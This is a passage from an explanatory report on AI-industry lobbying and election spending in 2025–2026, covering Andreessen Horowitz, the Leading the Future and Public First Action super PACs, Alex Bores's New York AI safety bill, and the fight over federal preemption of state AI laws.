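The repost puts the firm's federal lobbying at $3.53 million in 2025, twice the total for 2024. A TechCrunch article from August 2025, *a16z spends $1.49M in Washington lobbying, while rivals mostly sit out*, gave $1.8 million for 2024 and $1.49 million for 2025 up to that point. To reach $3.53 million, the firm would have had to spend about $2 million more by the end of the year, which is plausible given the defense bill and the executive order. That total also covers the firm's other interests, such as cryptocurrency and defense. It is still less than half of what ByteDance spent in 2023, so if the aides are right about the firm's influence, its lobbying budget doesn't explain much of it.

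Reports differ on the election money. According to the repost, Andreessen and his co-founder, Ben Horowitz, put $50 million into Leading the Future, a $100 million super PAC that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported from election filings that each had given $12.5 million, or $25 million together. The repost's figure may include pledges. The group announced $100 million when it launched in August 2025, but it and its affiliates had raised only $50.8 million by the end of the year. By either figure, the two men supplied about half of the group's money.

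Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, sponsored a bill requiring developers of the most advanced AI models to adopt safety protocols against catastrophes, such as someone using AI to make deadly weapons. NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, a group that Andreessen Horowitz helped set up, lobbied against it. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported that they failed to stop the bill in the legislature in June 2025 and then turned to Governor Kathy Hochul.

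Bores had agreed to apply the strictest rules only to the largest companies, and asked the firm's policy staff how to define small, medium and large developers. According to the repost, the firm suggested that a "small" developer could have up to $50 billion a year in revenue from AI products. No other source confirms this number. Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousands and hundred millions, so a translator can easily be off by a factor of ten or more. Bores complained that the definition would exempt practically every company, which suggests the real threshold was very high but doesn't show what it was.

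Governor Hochul signed a weaker version of the bill in December. A month earlier, she had accused the White House of trying to "shield big corporations" with its draft order on state laws. Several companies had lobbied for changes to the New York bill, so the outcome can't be credited to Andreessen Horowitz alone.

### Money on both sides

Two days after the Andreessen Horowitz story, Birnbaum reported in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* that the industry's critics had found a wealthy backer too. Anthropic, an AI developer, was giving the $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI regulation. The group's first advertisements promoted Blackburn, who was by then running for governor of Tennessee. An affiliated super PAC supported Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who wanted to keep advanced chips from China. Public First Action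 did not say what the advertisements cost or how much it had raised from anyone else. Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million that year and said it had $70 million on hand.

By then Bores was running for Congress in Manhattan, and Leading the Future was paying for attacks on him. In June he lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher. Fortune (2026) reported that groups favoring AI safety rules, including Public First Action, had spent $19 million to help Bores, and that Leading the Future had spent $8 million. Since the groups backing Bores spent more than twice as much, his loss is poor evidence that the industry's money defeated him. Lasher told both camps, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you".

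Gandhi had told Birnbaum and Seddiq that lawmakers everywhere were aware of the $100 million the industry could use against them. That fear may have faded. According to PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation*, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia dropped a broad AI and child safety bill under pressure from the industry and the White House, but later beat a state senator whom Leading the Future supported and said he would revive the bill. The group still had $31 million for the general election, and as of July, candidates were not yet clearly winning or losing on AI alone, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

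Birnbaum's most recent confirmed AI story, *AI schism grips Washington as Tech, Labor vie for upper hand*, dates from around March 2026. Written with Seddiq, it contrasts two events held in the same week. Companies including OpenAI and Google funded a gathering where executives and Trump officials praised AI. Two days later the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, brought labor leaders and lawmakers together to plan a response to AI's threat to jobs. Unions had hardly figured in Birnbaum's stories about the moratorium, which were mostly about companies, states and factions of the Republican Party.

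### Where preemption stands

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress the framework the December order had called for. It asked Congress to override state AI laws, including safety and discrimination rules. Technology companies and venture capitalists praised it, while legislators in states with such laws objected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026).

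Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June Congress had stalled and states were passing more AI laws. Many of the new measures were narrower than earlier bills, some of which governors had vetoed as too hard on the industry. The new measures covered children's use of chatbots, employers' use of AI, and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe. The industry was no longer united. Nolan (2026), in *As AI CEOs clash over regulation, a new culture war is brewing*, described technology leaders in September as split over who should regulate advanced AI. Unless Congress acts, state AI laws remain in force except where a court blocks them or a state gives way to the threat of losing federal money.
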